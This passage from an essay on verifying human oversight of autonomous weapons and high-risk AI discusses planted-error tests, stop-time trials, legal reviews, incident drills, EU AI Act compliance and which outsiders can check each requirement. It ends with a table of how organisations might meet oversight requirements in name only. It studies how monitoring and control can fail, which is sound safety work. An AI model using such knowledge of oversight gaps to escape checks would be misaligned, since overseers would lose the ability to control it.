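An army would find the method harder to use. If a screener misses a false bomb, nothing happens, because the bomb isn't in the bag. If an officer approves a false target, the system has to cancel the strike before anyone fires, and if that step fails, the strike could destroy a building that the testers knew was a clinic. An army could test more safely on a copy of the system, mixing in old nominations that later turned out to be wrong, though officers who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual.

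Feedback can also do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it hasn't added one. Airports search the bag in that case. An officer who doubts a target might likewise approve it after learning that it isn't a planted error, so an army would need a similar rule.

Planted errors also test only for mistakes the testers thought of. If the testers use the same outdated map as the reviewers, the test won't reveal that a building on it is now a school.

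### Decisions without a right answer

Testers can plant an error only where there is a right answer, and the hardest part of judgment often has none. An example is deciding whether three civilian deaths are excessive for destroying an ammunition store.

Testers can instead change one fact and see whether the decision changes. They could give 40 officers a file on the ammunition store, with three expected deaths in half of the files and 30 in the other half. If about the same share of officers approve the strike in both groups, the expected deaths probably had little influence on their decisions. The testers could then vary the value of the ammunition, or move a school closer. The test requires only that facts which ought to matter make some difference to the decisions, so officers can disagree with one another and with the testers.

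This works less well for judgment that people exercise long before a strike. A colonel who sets the software's thresholds once a month makes 12 such decisions a year, too few for statistics. An auditor would have to read the minutes of the meeting to see what the colonel asked, what data they received and whether they changed anything.

### Trials of limits and stopping times

Tests of control require fewer people and more weapons. A weapon fails if it leaves the area its commander set, keeps searching after its time runs out, or continues after someone tries to stop it. Testers can try to cause each failure on a test range, for example by jamming a drone's satellite navigation near the edge of the permitted area. They should measure the stopping time from when the problem appears on the operator's screen, not from when the operator presses the button, because noticing the problem and deciding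 to stop the weapon can take most of the time available.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* applies the same idea to AI agents and divides the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to an automatic warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. A company that measures each part separately can see whether it needs better monitors or more staff.

A stop signal that has been tested only 30 times, and worked every time, could still fail up to about one time in ten. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts, testers need about 300 successes in a row. They may have to start again after a major software change.

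Control also requires foresight, so before each exercise commanders should write down what they expect the weapon to attack. If a commander expects it to ignore tractors and it attacks two, the commander didn't control its effects, even if the stop button works.

The American directive on autonomous weapons makes the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation responsible for standards of realistic testing and for data collection after a weapon enters service. The director's office is separate from the armed services that buy the weapons, which makes its findings more credible. In May 2025, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46 people. The Department of Defense also tells senior officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for its AI ethical principles. One of those principles requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgment, so these officials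 should already be working out how to test for that judgment.

In Geneva, the ICRC said it was essential to keep the July draft's provisions on testing weapons in realistic and variable environments. Stop Killer Robots's *Box IV* statement (2026) cautioned against testing based on "realistic simulations". Testers can hardly avoid simulations, since they can't release an armed drone in a real street full of civilians. But a simulated street contains only the behaviour its programmers thought of, so a weapon that passes in simulation should still be tested on a range with real sensors, weather and jamming.

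### Legal reviews

The Pentagon also requires a preliminary legal review of a new weapon before formal development and a complete one before fielding. A weapon fails the review if the lawyers conclude that its intended use would break domestic or international law.

A legal review can check control fairly well if the lawyers have good test results. They can assess whether a drone's error rate is acceptable in the places where the army plans to use it, and might clear it for the open sea but not for a city. They can't check the judgment of a commander who hasn't yet received the weapon. A review also becomes outdated when the software changes. The December draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS would therefore have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets.

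Other governments rarely see the results. The draft only encourages states to share their practices voluntarily, and it allows for national security and commercial secrecy. Acheson reported in January that observers objected to legal reviews, testing and training being treated as recommendations. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in September that it understood each state to conduct legal reviews under its own obligations. A state could therefore approve its own weapon under its own procedure without showing anyone the review.

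### Drills and real incidents

Responsibility is the hardest of the four to test in advance, because a rule about who will answer for an outcome matters most after something has gone wrong. A drill can still expose some failures beforehand. An inspector could pick ten past strikes at random and give the unit a day to find out who approved each one, what information they had, who set the limits and who would investigate a complaint. The unit fails the requirement if nobody can answer or if two officers each name the other.

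*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a template for documenting who oversees an AI system, what these people can see and how they can intervene. Filling it in for a hiring example with two official overseers revealed the second problem, a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

The inspector should also ask what the named person could have changed, in case they are only there to take the blame. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls an arrangement that only looks like control "fictional human oversight". The paper's suggested checks include near-miss reports and later analysis of whether reviewers could actually change outcomes.

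After a real incident, the evidence is whether the organisation preserved the records, published its findings, compensated the victims and disciplined anyone, and how senior the disciplined people were. The EU's AI Act generally requires developers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten days if someone has died. It is easy to prove that a developer missed the deadline, but reporting on time doesn't mean that anyone will be held responsible for the death.

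### Checklists and experiments under the EU AI Act

The AI Act doesn't specify how effective human oversight of a high-risk system has to be. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments.

A checklist can confirm that the system has a stop button and that the manual covers automation bias. The random reviewers would pass, since they have the button and may well have read the manual. An experiment would plant errors and measure how many the overseers catch. The experiment costs much more than the checklist, and a bad result can be hard to interpret. If a bank's staff miss most of the errors, the cause may be the developer's interface or the bank's limit of 30 seconds per case. Testers could separate the two by giving the same staff more time, and then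 a different interface.

European standards bodies have been drafting a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. If the standard requires only a checklist, developers will have little reason to pay for experiments. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, the Act also lets developers assess their own systems.

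Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the right measure in principle, but serious harm may be so rare that a hospital would need years of data to see a difference. The hospital can test oversight sooner by planting errors, provided they resemble real ones.

### Who can check

The organisation that operates the system can run all of these tests because it has the logs, the staff and the weapon. But it has a reason to plant errors that are easy to catch, and then report a high score. An outside inspector who chooses the errors would solve much of this problem, though for military systems the inspector needs a security clearance and usually works for the same government.

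A supplier with access to logs can see what its model recommended and perhaps how quickly the next request arrived. OpenAI says it can independently verify that the Pentagon respects its red lines, but a supplier normally can't see what else an officer read or whether a strike followed. A supplier could plant errors in its model's advice to test whether officers catch them, but only with the customer's agreement, since secretly giving an army bad targets would be sabotage.

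Courts examine a decision long after it was made, but they have powers that a supplier lacks. A judge can order a company to hand over its logs and can question the reviewer under oath. The logs and testimony can establish whether a person acted before the decision took effect, how long they took and who had authority. They can't recreate what the reviewer was thinking two years earlier, and in military cases secrecy may keep the records out of court.

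In civilian life, outsiders can run some tests without permission. A regulator can send an employer pairs of invented job applications that differ in one detail, as discrimination researchers have long done. The replies show whether the detail changed the outcome, but not whether a person or a program made the decision.

A state checking another state's compliance has the least evidence. Arms inspectors can count missiles or measure chemicals, but the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting that the owner can change after the inspectors leave. States haven't agreed to any such inspections.

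In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that an army keep a secret record of each attack and give an international body a cryptographic code calculated from the record. If someone later questioned the attack, the army could disclose the record, and the code would show whether it had been changed. This would make it difficult to invent an approval afterwards, but it wouldn't prevent an army from recording a false approval at the time or show whether the person who approved the attack had thought about it.

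Responsibility is the easiest requirement for a foreign government to observe, because apologies, payments and trials are often public. A foreign government usually can't tell whether a human was in the loop, although this is the easiest requirement for the army itself to check.

| Requirement | What it demands | How an organisation can meet it in name only | Test | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
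| Human in the loop | A person acts before the system's action takes effect | Someone approves everything unread | Withhold approval and see whether the system acts; match approvals to actions in the logs | The operator; a court, or a supplier with enough access to the logs |
| Human judgment | A person weighs the facts and values of the case | Reviewers reject a plausible number of cases at random | Plant errors and count false alarms; change one fact and compare decisions | The operator, or an inspector with access to its staff |
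| Human control | People can foresee, limit and stop what the system does | A stop button works, but too slowly to prevent the harm | Trials of limits and stopping times; written predictions before exercises | The operator or an independent test office; a supplier for parts of the system |
| Human responsibility | An identifiable person or state answers for the outcome | A form names someone who could not have changed anything | Drills on past cases; investigation, payment and discipline after an incident | An inspector before an incident; courts, the public and other states afterwards |
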